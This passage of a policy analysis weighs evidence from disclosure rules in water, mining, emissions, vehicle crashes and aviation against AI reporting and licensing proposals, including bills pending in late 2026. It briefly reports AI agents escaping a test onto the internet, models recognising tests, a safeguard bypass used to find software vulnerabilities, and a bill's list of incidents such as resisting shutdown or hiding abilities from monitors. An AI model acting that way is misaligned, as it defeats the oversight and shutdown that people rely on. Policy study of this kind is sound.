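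Baker and colleagues think the most likely explanation for the change is that the water systems learned something about their own operations by measuring and reporting violations, though the researchers had no data to test this directly. Customers do not seem to have forced the change. They can rarely switch to another water company, and the water they drink is a tiny share of what they buy. Systems also responded about equally whatever the income or politics of the people they served.

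The main doubt is whether the violation records are reliable. Federal auditors estimated that states correctly passed on only 76 percent of health violations to the EPA. A water system can also take samples when and where it expects a clean result, and earlier research had found some doing so. An AI developer that chooses its own safety tests could similarly pick ones it expects to pass. According to *EPA’s New Rules for Drinking Water Right-to-Know Reporting Are a ‘Mixed Bag’* (2024), from the environmental group NRDC, the revised federal rules still do not explicitly forbid false or misleading claims in the reports to customers. California's SB 53 is stricter about such claims by AI developers.

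Water systems also had to meet legal limits. A system that disclosed a violation was admitting that it had broken a substantive rule, and its operators usually knew how to fix the problem. An AI developer that reported a bad test result in 2024 would not have broken any rule.

### Mine safety and data breaches

The 2010 Dodd-Frank Act requires mine owners registered with the Securities and Exchange Commission to include their safety records in their financial reports. These records were already public, so the law only made it easier for investors to come across them.

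*The Real Effects of Mandatory Dissemination of Non-Financial Information through Financial Reports* (Christensen, Floyd and colleagues, 2016) compared the mines of registered owners with other mines. According to Woody's *Academics Assess Benefits of Disclosure as Tool for Social Change*, safety citations per hour of inspection fell by about 11 percent and injuries by 13 percent at those owners' mines, but the mines also became less productive. Share prices and mutual fund holdings suggest that investors had become more aware of safety.

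Registered mine owners may have changed their behavior for reasons other than the Dodd-Frank reporting rule. In April 2010, three months before Dodd-Frank became law, an explosion killed 29 miners at a West Virginia mine owned by a listed company, which gave other listed companies good reason to prevent a similar accident. The fall in citations is still fairly convincing because government inspectors issue them, whereas the mines report their own injury figures.

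State data-breach laws work differently, because the people who receive a notice can act on it. Companies must tell customers when someone has stolen or exposed their personal information, and customers can then cancel a card or freeze a credit file. In *Do Data Breach Disclosure Laws Reduce Identity Theft?* (2011), Sasha Romanosky, Rahul Telang and Alessandro Acquisti used the differences in when states adopted these laws to measure their effect. From federal identity-theft data for 2002 to 2009, they estimated that the laws reduced identity theft caused by breaches by 6.1 percent on average.

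The effect is small, and the data are imperfect because victims often do not know how a thief got their details. It is also unclear how much of the improvement came from companies protecting data better and how much from customers protecting themselves. The 2023 AI order did not help people outside government protect themselves in this way, because it gave them no warning to act on. The June 2026 order comes closer, since it is meant to help hospitals and utilities fix software flaws before attackers can use a new model to find them.

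### Greenhouse gases before and after publication

The most useful study for judging confidential AI reports is about greenhouse gases, because American facilities had to measure and report their emissions before the public saw the figures. The EPA's program covered more than 6,200 facilities in 2010, which together produced about half of the country's emissions. The facilities began measuring that January and had to file their first reports by the end of September 2011. The EPA published them in January 2012.

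Tomar (2023), in *Greenhouse Gas Disclosure and Emissions Benchmarking*, compared American facilities that reported their emissions to the EPA with Canadian facilities, which had been disclosing theirs since 2004. The American facilities' emissions fell by 7.9 percent after the reports became public, but he found no significant change while only the EPA could see the reports.

This is real evidence that publication matters, but it is weaker than it first looks. Most American facilities had no official figures before 2010, so Tomar estimated their carbon dioxide emissions from carbon monoxide data. One of his more precise estimates for the period before publication ranges from a 3 percent fall to an 11 percent rise. A fall as large as the later one is therefore unlikely, but a small one is possible, and Tomar leaves any stronger claim to future research. The facilities also knew that publication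 was coming, and the strictly confidential stage lasted only a few months after the first filing deadline, so the results do not show what years of permanently confidential reporting would do.

Tomar attributes the fall to managers comparing their plants with their rivals'. Emissions within an industry became more alike after publication, and the plants that looked worst made larger cuts. Fear of legislation seems to have mattered too, since plants in states whose senators supported climate laws cut their emissions by about 5 percent more than others. He found no strong evidence of pressure from investors, customers or the public.

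The main objection is that companies may have moved pollution to places where they did not have to report it. Yang, Muller and Liang, in the *Journal of Accounting, Auditing & Finance*, found that power plants covered by the program cut their emission rates by 7 percent, but found no reduction across whole companies. Firms that owned both covered and exempt plants had shifted emissions to the exempt ones. An earlier version of the study found that emissions rose by at least 25 percent at some small exempt plants, according to NBER's *Emissions Disclosure Requirements Lower CO₂ Output* (2021). Tomar, who studied many industries, found no sign that companies had cut production or moved it abroad.

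The two studies also differ on the role of investors. Yang and colleagues found larger cuts at plants with publicly traded owners, which they take as a sign of shareholder pressure. Tomar found larger cuts at plants whose owners were not publicly traded, though he gives this result little weight.

An AI developer could respond much as the power companies did. It could do its riskiest work on models just below the compute threshold, and its reports would then make it look more cautious than it was.

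Congress funded the program mainly to gather data for possible climate rules. Putting a price on emissions had considerable support at the time, but Congress never did so. In September 2025 the EPA proposed to end most of the program. CBS News' *Trump administration plans to end EPA's greenhouse gas tracking program* quotes EPA administrator Lee Zeldin as saying the program was "not directly related to a potential regulation" and had no material effect on health or the environment. Tomar's results count against the second claim. By late October 2026 the EPA had not finalized the repeal but had twice delayed the deadline for the latest reports, according to National Law Review's *States Continue to Expand GHG Reporting as EPA Delays Federal Requirements Again* (2026). A reporting program can last for years without leading to a rule, but its opponents can eventually cite the lack of one as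 a reason to end it.

### Crash reports for automated vehicles

In June 2021 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) ordered a list of companies to report certain crashes involving automated driving or advanced driver assistance systems. Like BIS, it used an existing power to collect information from a small group of technology companies. NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* requires a company to report a sufficiently serious crash if the system was in use within 30 seconds of it. NHTSA publishes the reports, although companies can ask it to withhold three fields, including the written account of the crash.

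By 2023, NHTSA had used these reports to encourage several voluntary recalls, according to the law firm Ballard Spahr (2023). NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) states that the reports also prompted an investigation, opened in October 2024, that covered about 2.4 million Teslas.

Waymo's recall shows how hard it is to tell whether the reports led to a particular repair. In May 2024 NHTSA opened an investigation into 22 incidents involving Waymo's driverless cars, including collisions with gates, chains and parked vehicles. NHTSA's *Unexpected ADS behavior* (2024) gives Waymo's reports under the order as the source for the collisions, and public sources for other incidents. A year later Waymo recalled the software on 1,212 vehicles. But Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034* (2025) states that the company was already working on the problem when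 the investigation began, and that every affected car had new software by the end of 2024, so the recall publicly recorded a repair that was already finished. NHTSA's attention may have sped up the repair, but there is no way to tell.

No known study has measured whether the order reduced crashes. Companies do not have to report how many vehicles they run or how far those vehicles drive, so a company with more crashes may simply have more cars on the road.

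The order's best-known enforcement case involved Cruise, then General Motors' driverless taxi business. In October 2023 a car knocked a pedestrian into the path of a Cruise vehicle, which hit her, stopped, and then dragged her about 20 feet. NHTSA's *Consent Order* notes that Cruise left the dragging out of its first two reports. NHTSA discovered the omission by watching video it had requested from the company.

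Cruise agreed to pay $1.5 million and to send NHTSA much more information, including the miles its cars drove and the measures it used to judge their safety. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation* announced a further $500,000 payment in a separate criminal case. Both sums were probably small for General Motors. California's withdrawal of Cruise's license was far more serious, and Cruise suspended driverless operations across the country (Chapman, 2024, in *NHTSA*).

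BIS would have had nothing like the Cruise video to check a developer's answers against.

Companies also cannot report data they have not recorded. In March 2026, federal crash investigators concluded that carmakers often cannot report properly because no federal rule requires driver-assistance systems to record crash data (Skores, 2026, *NTSB says ‘automation overreliance’ contributed to fatal SUV crashes in 2024*). Tesla filed some reports months late and blamed a data-collection problem that it said it had fixed, according to Claims Journal (2025). According to a letter from Senator Markey's office, Tesla may receive no data at all from a crash violent enough to destroy a car's communications. OpenAI's proposal to require developers to monitor models during training and testing would address the same weakness in AI incident reports.

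NHTSA can act on the crash reports because federal law already requires carmakers to fix safety defects, and the agency can order a recall. The reports help it decide what to investigate. BIS had no comparable power over a dangerous AI model.

### A confidential system in aviation

Confidential reporting can still be useful if someone passes on the lessons. Since 1976, pilots, air traffic controllers and mechanics have voluntarily sent accounts of errors and near misses to NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System. NASA removes identifying details, warns the aviation authorities about hazards, and publishes many of the accounts in a searchable database. The Federal Aviation Administration generally waives the penalty for an unintentional violation if the person reported it within ten days.

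Nobody has a good estimate of how many aviation accidents this reporting has prevented. Because reporting is voluntary, the number of reports does not measure how often a mistake happens, and flying has become safer for many other reasons. The main evidence for the system is the individual hazards that would otherwise have gone unnoticed.

NASA keeps the reporter's identity secret but shares what the reporter learned, whereas BIS planned to keep both secret. A system like NASA's for AI would also give companies a reason to report near misses. They lacked one in summer 2026, when the developers that disclosed incidents received letters and subpoenas. Anonymity would be harder to protect in AI, though, because there are so few frontier developers that an expert could often guess which company a report came from.

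### Plans that companies write themselves

Some rules require a company to study its own risks and write a plan. Cary Coglianese and David Lazer argue in *Management-Based Regulation* (2003) that this approach suits industries where firms differ widely and regulators cannot easily measure the result they want. That is a fair description of frontier AI, and it is the best theoretical argument for laws such as SB 53.

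Bennear tested the idea in a 2007 study of state laws on toxic chemicals. These laws required manufacturing plants to look for ways to use or release less, but most did not require them to act on what they found. She compared plants in states with and without such laws and found that the laws reduced releases by nearly 30 percent. The effect faded after about six years, perhaps because managers had by then made the cheap improvements. Her data came from the Toxics Release Inventory, so some of the reduction may again be only in what plants reported. States that passed these laws may also have differed from the rest in other ways.

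Many of these plants could save money by wasting fewer chemicals, so the law only had to make managers look for the savings. But an AI developer that studies its risks may find that it needs to delay a product, which costs money. SB 53 deals with this by making developers follow their own frameworks. That gives them a reason to promise less, which plant managers didn't have because they could ignore their plans. SB 53 therefore seems unlikely to produce an effect as large as the one Bennear found.

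### The case against mandated disclosure

Omri Ben-Shahar and Carl Schneider made the best-known general case against disclosure rules in *The Failure of Mandated Disclosure* (2011). They argue that disclosure works only if lawmakers choose the right information, companies present it clearly, and readers notice it, understand it and use it well, and that all of this rarely happens. Most people never read loan documents or privacy policies, and every new disclosure competes with the others for their attention. Lawmakers keep adding more because disclosure costs the government little and offends few people. Lawmakers can then feel they have dealt with a problem without trying a better remedy.

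Ben-Shahar and Schneider are probably right that few people read most disclosures, but the water reports seem to have worked anyway. Having to write a report can change an organization even if its customers never read it. Their examples also mostly involve consumers facing unfamiliar decisions. The reports to BIS would have covered only a few companies and gone to officials whose job was to read them.

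The objection that disclosure crowds out better remedies is harder to answer. Zvi had the same worry about Biden's order. There is little sign that the order stopped Congress from passing something stronger, since Congress was not close to doing so. But a reporting duty that looks like oversight can make stronger rules seem less urgent.

*Full Disclosure* (2007), by Archon Fung, Mary Graham and David Weil, is more optimistic. It describes an "action cycle" in which people use the information in a decision they already make, and companies notice the change in behavior and improve. For this to work, people must find the information valuable, understand it, and have it when they are deciding. Companies must also be able to see how people are responding and have a reason to care. Restaurant hygiene grades are a good example, because diners see the grade in the window before they go in, and owners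 notice when they lose customers.

The greenhouse gas program hardly fits this pattern, since few customers looked up a factory's emissions, though its competitors could. The cycle therefore needs a reader with some influence over the company, whether a customer, a rival or a legislator.

### Which of these effects the 2023 AI reports could have had

| Reporting rule | Who sees the reports | Measured change | Likely reason |
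|---|---|---|---|
| Toxics Release Inventory | Public | Reported releases fell by nearly half; cause disputed | Pressure from investors and the public |
| Drinking-water reports | Customers | About 33% fewer health violations | Systems learned from their own data |
| Mine-safety records | Investors | 11% fewer citations, 13% fewer injuries | Investors paid more attention |
| Greenhouse gas reports | EPA, then the public | 7.9% lower emissions after publication | Comparison with rivals; fear of new laws |
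| Data-breach notices | Affected customers | 6.1% less identity theft from breaches | Better security; customers protected themselves |
| Crash reports | NHTSA and the public | Investigations and recalls; effect on crashes unknown | NHTSA can order repairs |
| NASA's aviation system | NASA, then the public without names | Unknown | Others learn from mistakes |
| Toxics planning laws | Mainly the plant itself | Nearly 30% lower releases for some years | Managers looked for improvements |

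The DPA's confidentiality rule prevented most public pressure on developers. It also kept them from comparing their results with their rivals', and such comparisons best explain the fall in greenhouse gas emissions.

Reporting could still have alerted executives to an alarming test result or to a test that nobody had run. Someone at each company would have had to compile a description of its security measures and its test results every quarter, and a senior manager or lawyer would probably have read the report before it went to BIS. But water systems had to test for named contaminants on a schedule, whereas BIS would have asked only for the results of "relevant" tests. Frontier developers were also already testing their models, so they had less to learn from a reporting requirement than a small water utility did.

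BIS could not order a developer to fix a problem, so officials who read an alarming report would have needed another power to act, such as the export controls the Commerce Department used on two Anthropic models in June 2026.

The reports could also have given Congress evidence for a later law, at least through classified or confidential briefings. Developers who expected such a law might have changed their conduct before it passed, as factories in states with climate-minded senators seem to have done. But AI developers had less reason to expect one, since Republicans had promised to repeal the order itself.

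### Where the comparison fails

A ton of carbon dioxide is the same at every factory, and the EPA prescribes how to measure it. Laboratories can also agree on how much bacteria is in a water sample. But there is no such unit for how much an AI model helps someone build a biological weapon. Two developers can run different tests, give their models different amounts of time and computation, and report scores that can't be properly compared. Measurement is also harder because a model may recognize that it is being tested.

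Publishing the 2023 reports would therefore not have been enough to reproduce the greenhouse gas result, because developers would first have needed common tests. Without them, publication could have rewarded a company that barely tested by making it look better than one that tested thoroughly and found a danger.

The harms also differ in how often they happen. Water violations and mining injuries are common enough for researchers to count them before and after a rule. The catastrophes that worried Biden's officials have not happened, so researchers would count zero whether or not a rule worked. There are also far too few frontier developers for a comparison like the one Baker and colleagues made with thousands of water systems. An average improvement may matter less too, because if nine developers become more careful and the tenth does not, the tenth can still release a dangerous model.

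Incidents are easier to count than capabilities because a model either escapes its test environment or doesn't, although people may disagree about what counts as an escape. Reports of escapes would be more like NHTSA's crash reports than the test scores BIS wanted. They would also need a measure of exposure, which the crash reports lack, because ten escapes in a million test runs would mean something quite different from ten in a hundred.

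## Licensing and the power to block a model

Under licensing, a developer has to apply, supply evidence and wait for permission before releasing a model. If the developer ignores a question or reports a bad test result, the licensing authority can refuse or delay permission, which keeps the model off the market without anyone going to court.

Licensing also shifts the burden of proof to the developer. An official worried by a report under the 2023 order would have had to find some other legal power to act and show that it applied. With licensing, the developer has to convince the official that the model is safe enough. Uncertainty about safety therefore counts against the developer, which matters a great deal for AI because safety tests leave so much uncertainty.

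### Four powers that people call licensing

People often use the word "licensing" for any power to keep a model off the market. It can mean four separate powers, and a government can have one without the others:

- licensing a company, as governments do with banks, by checking its staff, security and procedures and then letting it release models without asking each time
- approving a model, as governments do with drugs, so that even a well-run company can get a refusal for a particular product
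- ordering a halt, which leaves companies free to release models but lets an official suspend one later
- suing for harm, which requires nobody's permission and relies on the threat of damages after an injury

The choice between checking a model before release and halting it afterward matters most for models with openly released weights. A halt order works on a model that runs on its developer's servers, as Anthropic showed when it disabled two models for every user in June 2026. It does little once thousands of people have downloaded the weights. Only a check before release, or a developer's fear of being sued, can prevent harm from a model released this way.

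### Proposals from 2023 to 2025

OpenAI's Sam Altman proposed a licensing agency to a Senate subcommittee in May 2023. That September the subcommittee's leaders, Democrat Richard Blumenthal and Republican Josh Hawley, published a one-page framework built around the idea. It called for an independent body to license companies that developed sophisticated general-purpose models, such as GPT-4, or models for risky uses such as facial recognition. To keep a license, a company would have to manage its risks, test models before release, control its training data and report incidents. The body would be able to audit applicants, and people harmed by AI would be able to sue.

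Blumenthal and Hawley would have made reporting one condition of a license, so a company that stopped reporting incidents could have lost its permission to operate. The 2023 order did not tie reporting to a license.

In *Frontier AI Regulation* (July 2023), Markus Anderljung, Joslyn Barnhart, Anton Korinek and colleagues argued that frontier models are hard to regulate because dangerous abilities can appear unexpectedly, developers struggle to make a released model reliably safe, and models spread quickly through theft, copying or open release. They proposed that governments develop safety standards, require registration and reporting so that officials can see what is happening, and create ways to make companies comply. They included licensing as one way to secure compliance, but presented it more cautiously than the other proposals. Biden's order, three months later, required reporting but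 left the standards voluntary.

Two later Senate bills also failed to become law. The *Preserving American Dominance* bill of December 2024 would have created an AI Safety Review Office in the Commerce Department. A 2025 bill from Senators Hawley and Blumenthal would have forbidden deploying an advanced system unless its developer took part in a federal testing program. Its definition of deployment, as reproduced by congress.wiki, expressly included open-source releases, so a developer could not have avoided the program by giving its model away.

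### The bills in Congress at the end of 2026

The American AI Security Act comes closest to requiring government approval of models. Representatives Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a Republican, introduced it on 10 November 2026. According to MeriTalk, before releasing a covered model or a substantially modified version, a developer would have to give the NSA access to it and information about its training, safety tests and deployment plans. The NSA would have 30 days, with a possible 30-day extension, to examine whether the model could enable serious cyberattacks or help with chemical, biological or radiological weapons. The developer would generally have to follow the NSA's recommendations before deploying the model, but could go ahead if the government missed its deadline.

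In a statement carried by Capitol Releases, Gottheimer praises the cooperation that followed Anthropic's Mythos announcement, but he argues for compulsion because the country can't count on every developer to act as responsibly. This is a good argument against relying on the June 2026 order alone, since a reckless developer is the most likely to decline a voluntary review.

Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, would create a power to halt models instead. Under the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), H.R. 9917, companies would have to keep the technical ability to shut down their systems and report certain incidents to the Department of Homeland Security within 15 days. Once an incident had occurred, the department could order anything from suspending one user to a full shutdown. Reportable incidents include a system that:

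- interferes with a lawful instruction to shut it down
- hides an ability or action from a monitor
- pursues a goal that neither its developer nor its operator intended
- unintentionally kills at least 10 people or causes $100 million in economic damage

The bill excludes anything that happens during red-teaming or other structured testing. That exclusion might cover the Hugging Face attack, which began during one of OpenAI's tests. But the bill defines red-teaming as testing in a controlled environment, and a lawyer could argue that the environment was no longer controlled once the agents reached the internet.

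A company could face fines of up to $20 million a day for defying a shutdown order and up to $2 million a day for other violations. OpenAI's reported third-quarter revenue averages about $109 million a day, so the larger fine would take about 18 percent of it. A company might conceivably pay the fine rather than comply. The department could also ask the Attorney General to seek a court order, which would be harder to treat as a business expense.

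The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), H.R. 9925, is the most detailed of the bills. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, wrote it to combine reporting, audits and emergency orders. It would license the organizations that check developers rather than the developers themselves. The government would have to revoke a checker's license if models the checker had verified turned out to be inadequately protected, unless the checker had identified the problem and the developer had failed to fix it. This would give checkers a reason to be strict even with the developers who pay them.

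Only the largest developers, with over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years, would have to hire a licensed checker. A checker that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have to refer it to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026). The Secretary could then restrict the model's release, internal use, or development.

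The bill sets out a procedure for these emergency orders:

1. The Secretary issues a provisional order, normally after giving the developer notice and a chance to fix the problem.
2. The developer has 10 days to ask for a hearing, and the Secretary has 30 days from the request to hold it and decide.
3. The provisional order lapses after 45 days at most, unless the Secretary replaces it with a final order based on a written finding.
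4. A final order lasts 90 days, and each renewal requires a new finding.

The Secretary has to prove the case at the hearing, whereas a license applicant would have to prove its model was safe. Violating an order could bring a fine of up to $10 million a day, and a willful violation could bring up to 10 years in prison.

In the Senate, John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar have been negotiating a bill that would give developers a duty of care to design products with the aim of preventing catastrophic risks. It would also let the government block some releases, subject to a challenge in federal court. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) relays these terms from Reuters and notes that the negotiators disagreed about who would run the safety tests. The negotiators had published no text by mid-September, and none is known to have been published since.

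| Measure | Who could block a model | When | If officials miss a deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| American AI Security Act | NSA, through its recommendations | Before release | The developer can release the model |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Department of Homeland Security | After an incident | The order stands; a request to reconsider fails after five days |
| FRONTIER Act | Secretary of Commerce | On finding an imminent catastrophic risk | The provisional order lapses |
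| Senate draft | The federal government; details undecided | Before release | Not settled publicly |

None of these bills had become law by early December 2026. Gottheimer's bill was before the House Energy and Commerce Committee and the Intelligence Committee, and the Kill Switch bill was before Homeland Security. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* page lists that bill as pending in Energy and Commerce and also referred to the Science Committee. They all expire when this Congress ends on 3 January 2027.

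Democrats won both chambers in November, and several want stricter laws. Lau, Frame and colleagues report in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026) that Trahan is reworking the FRONTIER Act and may proceed without Obernolte. The original would override state laws such as SB 53, while her new version would override only weaker ones. The override faced strong opposition from the start. In Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), Brad Carson of Americans for Responsible Innovation calls a similar provision in an earlier draft a "generational mistake".

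A bill by Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar would go much further, banning the release of superintelligence and pausing advanced development until a federal safety agency exists, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). Hawley and Senator Chris Murphy would instead let victims of hacking by AI agents sue. But AP found no clear consensus in December on which ideas could make it into a final law, and the Democrats' majorities fall short of the two-thirds needed to override a Trump veto.

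### One model under four sets of rules

Suppose a developer with $2 billion in annual revenue finishes training a model on 1 March, using more than 10^26 operations. On 1 April, the developer finds in its own tests that the model can break into a well-defended company network without human help. The developer plans to start selling access to the model on 1 May.

If BIS had finished its rule under the 2023 order, the developer would have notified BIS in January of the planned training run and filed its next notice on 15 April. If BIS sent questions on 20 April, the answers would be due on 20 May, when customers could already have been using the model for almost three weeks. BIS could ask for clarification but could not stop the sales, and the public would learn nothing from the report.

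Under the June 2026 order, the developer could ask the NSA whether the model met the classified benchmark and then give the government up to 30 days of access. Officials would see the model's hacking ability and could start getting vulnerable software fixed. If the developer never asked, officials might not find out about that ability. The order doesn't give anyone the power to stop the release, although the Commerce Department could again try export controls.

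Under California's SB 53, the result depends on whether the developer promised in its own safety framework to hold back such a model. If it did, it could be fined up to $1 million for releasing the model. Otherwise it could go ahead, but would have to publish a summary of its risk assessment, which it could redact, by the release date. It would have no incident to report, because nothing had happened outside a test.

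Under the American AI Security Act, the developer would have to give the NSA access before releasing the model. A review that began on 1 April would end on 1 May, or on 31 May if extended. The NSA might recommend limiting the model's hacking functions to vetted security teams, and the developer would generally have to do that before release. If the NSA missed the deadline, the developer could release the model unchanged.

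| Measure | Who learns of the hacking ability before release | Who can stop the release |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 order, with the BIS rule | Possibly nobody outside the company | Nobody |
| June 2026 order | NSA and other agencies, if the developer volunteers | Nobody under the order itself |
| SB 53 | Possibly nobody outside the company | Nobody directly; a fine if the developer breaks its own promise |
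| American AI Security Act | NSA | NSA, if it acts in time |

The comparison assumes that the developer ran a good test. If it had run a poor one and noticed nothing, its reports under the 2023 order and SB 53 would have been honest but useless. Under either the June order or Gottheimer's bill, the NSA could still find the danger by running its own tests, so access to the model matters as much as the power to refuse.

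The two bills that rely on halt orders might not stop this release. The Kill Switch bill requires an incident outside testing before a halt can be ordered. The FRONTIER Act requires an imminent risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or of over $1 billion in property damage, and the Secretary might struggle to show such a risk for a model nobody had yet misused.

### What approval has done in other industries

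The best-known success of product approval is keeping thalidomide off the US market. In 1960 the drug company Merrell applied to sell it in the United States as a sedative. Under a 1938 law, a new drug could go on sale after 60 days unless the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) objected. Frances Kelsey, the FDA reviewer, kept telling Merrell that its application was incomplete, which restarted the 60-day period. By the time Merrell withdrew the application in 1962, doctors had linked the drug to severe birth defects. About 10,000 children were affected worldwide, but only 17 cases are known in the United States.

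Kelsey did not know about the birth defects when she began to delay the application. She was able to protect the public because the company had the burden of proof and had not met it. Congress removed the automatic deadline in 1962, so that a drug needed the FDA's explicit approval. Gottheimer's bill would bring a similar deadline to AI. The NSA could not extend its review as Kelsey did unless the final rules let it pause the deadline when a developer's information was incomplete.

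While Merrell waited for approval, it was still able to give thalidomide to more than 1,000 American doctors for supposed trials, and some of the American cases of birth defects came from those samples. An AI law that required approval only for public release would similarly not cover a model that the developer was already using internally or sharing with selected partners.

Patients may die while waiting for a good drug to be approved. Sam Peltzman estimated in *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation* (1973) that the 1962 law more than halved the number of new drugs reaching the market each year. Drug research also became less productive in Britain over the same period, so the law probably does not explain the whole fall. In 1992 Congress let the FDA charge companies fees to hire more reviewers, in return for targets on review times. Philipson and colleagues estimated in *Cost-benefit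 analysis of the FDA* (2008) that the faster reviews saved 140,000 to 310,000 years of life, while any additional unsafe drugs led to the loss of at most about 56,000.

But deadlines may have made some decisions worse. Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn found in *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems* (2008) that drugs approved shortly before a deadline were more likely to have serious safety problems later. FDA staff disputed their data. Overall, the evidence supports paying for more reviewers more clearly than it supports short deadlines.

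Licensing can fail when the applicant controls the information, so it still requires honest reports and someone who can check them. For example, Boeing employees did much of the certification work on the 737 MAX on behalf of the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). Boeing later admitted that two of its pilots had deceived the FAA about a flight-control system that could push the plane's nose down. Two 737 MAX crashes, in 2018 and 2019, killed 346 people.

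The FAA also had the power to ground the plane and was slow to use it. After the first crash, its own analysis estimated that the fleet could suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime without a fix. The agency let the planes keep flying until after the second crash. These failures don't make certification worthless, and American airlines went almost 16 years, from 2009 to 2025, without a major fatal crash. But better training, air traffic control and accident investigation also contributed to that record, and it is hard to say how much came from certification.

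Nuclear power shows how slow licensing can be. NuScale applied for approval of a small reactor design at the end of 2016 and received it in January 2023, after spending over $500 million. By then it wanted to build a more powerful version, which needed a separate approval. An AI model would be obsolete long before a six-year review ended.

The nuclear industry also has a serious example of regulatory capture, in which an authority ends up serving the companies it oversees. An investigation commissioned by Japan's parliament blamed the 2011 Fukushima accident on collusion between the government, the regulators and the plant's operator. The United States had tried to reduce this danger in the 1970s by separating nuclear regulation from the agency that promoted nuclear power. The FRONTIER Act would give authority over emergency orders to the Commerce Department, whose main job is to promote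 American business.

Even a strict licensing standard is weak without enforcement. American companies need FDA authorization to sell e-cigarettes. By mid-2025 the agency had authorized 39 products, but shops were selling thousands of others, many of them made in China. The FDA could refuse an application, but it struggled to remove products from sellers who never applied. An AI regulator could have the same trouble with a foreign developer that published its weights online.

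### China's filing system

China calls its system filing, but in practice it differs little from licensing. Its Interim Measures for generative AI, which took effect in August 2023, require providers of public-facing services that could influence opinion or mobilize people to carry out a security assessment and file details of their algorithms with the authorities. As written, the earlier rules on algorithms let a company file within 10 working days after launch.

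In practice, developers of public chatbots have waited for the Cyberspace Administration of China to accept their filing before launching. Baidu opened its Ernie Bot to the general public at the end of August 2023, after becoming one of the first to clear the process. By the end of 2024, the administration had registered 302 generative AI services. Officials can ask for changes or not accept a filing, so developers in effect need their permission to launch.

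New York's RAISE Act also requires large developers to file a statement before operating, but it does not call for officials to examine the model. Chinese regulators do examine how a service behaves. Under a 2024 technical standard, developers were to prepare at least 2,000 test questions and show that at least 90 percent of sampled answers were acceptable. The standard also included tests of whether models refused the questions they should, without refusing too many ordinary ones.

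These numbers show that a government can write an approval standard for AI quickly if it knows what it wants. The Chinese government mainly wanted to control content, including political speech, which is much easier to check than whether a model could help with a novel cyberattack. The system is therefore weak evidence of whether officials could screen models for catastrophic risks. It also applies only to services offered to the public in China, so a developer can do research or serve foreigners without this kind of filing.

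China approved hundreds of AI services, and Chinese companies remained competitive, which is evidence against the claim that any approval system must cripple an AI industry. But the Chinese government also used the approval requirement to control models' output, which supports another fear about licensing.

### Objections to licensing

#### Nobody agrees on the standard

Anthropic supports a power to block models, but it has made this objection from experience. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the June export controls followed a report by Amazon researchers, who had bypassed the model's safeguards and got it to find software vulnerabilities. Anthropic then tested weaker models and found that several could identify the same vulnerabilities. It complained that governments had no agreed standard for when to act on such findings. Its earlier *Statement on the US government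 directive to suspend access* had argued that applying the government's standard across the industry would essentially halt new releases.

Anthropic had an obvious interest in minimizing the problem, and the government has not published its evidence. But the complaint about standards is sound, because developers do not know how to prevent every bypass, so no current model can pass if any successful bypass justifies a refusal.

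Anthropic and several partners have proposed scoring a bypass by how much ability it adds beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easy it is to use, and how easy it is to find. The FRONTIER Act's test is whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. That is a sensible goal, but two honest experts could apply it to the same model and disagree completely. The lack of a standard is a stronger objection to requiring approval for every model than to an emergency power, which only requires officials to identify extreme cases.

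#### The government lacks the staff

Testing takes rare skills, and a rushed review may be worse than none if people trust the result. In Axios' *Anthropic-U.S. battle highlights AI power struggle* (2026), Helen Toner of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology warns that testers will be under pressure to finish quickly if they check a model immediately before its release. She would rather have each company's most capable models assessed regularly, perhaps every quarter, because even an unreleased model can leak or be misused internally. BIS had also proposed a quarterly schedule in 2024, but for written reports.

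Gottheimer would have the NSA review models because he thinks outside testers lack the capacity and security clearances to replace it. The workload might be manageable. If six developers each released four covered models a year, the NSA would have 24 reviews a year, with about two under way at any time if each took 30 days, or four if each took 60. The workload would grow quickly if "substantial modification" included routine updates. Charging developers fees, as the FDA does, could pay for staff but would not increase the number of qualified experts available to hire.

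#### Large companies would benefit

Altman's 2023 proposal made critics suspicious because a market leader was asking for a barrier to entry. OpenAI renewed the suspicion in June 2026 by proposing a binding national framework that would require developers of the most powerful models to have CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing center, test them before release. The Decoder's *Trump's new executive order wants AI companies to voluntarily submit models* attributes the proposal both to real concern about safety and to business interests, since large, well-funded companies would find compulsory reviews easier to handle. Mandatory testing alone is not licensing, because a company might fail the test and still release the model.

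Anthropic's Dario Amodei went further that month. According to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*, he wants a government agency to be able to block or withdraw models that pose unacceptable risks, and compares this to FAA aircraft inspections.

High thresholds answer much of this objection. Under the FRONTIER Act, a startup that adapts someone else's model would not have to hire a licensed checker. The Act's heaviest duties begin at $10 billion in AI spending over three years. The problem remains for a new developer just large enough to need approval. A two-month wait could use up much of its cash, while an established rival would still have other models to sell.

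#### China would catch up

Trump has resisted anything that could hold back the industry, which he considers critical to competition with other countries. His concern has some merit because the best Chinese models are only months behind, and a 60-day review would use up a meaningful part of that lead.

In New Jersey 101.5's *NJ congressman wants AI safety checks before powerful models go public*, Gottheimer said his bill was about winning the race "the right way". A more specific reply is that the bill delays deployment, so a developer could presumably keep using the new model for its own research during the review. The delay would mainly affect customers. A review might also make it harder for Chinese companies or spies to copy a model, if the NSA found weaknesses in its security before release.

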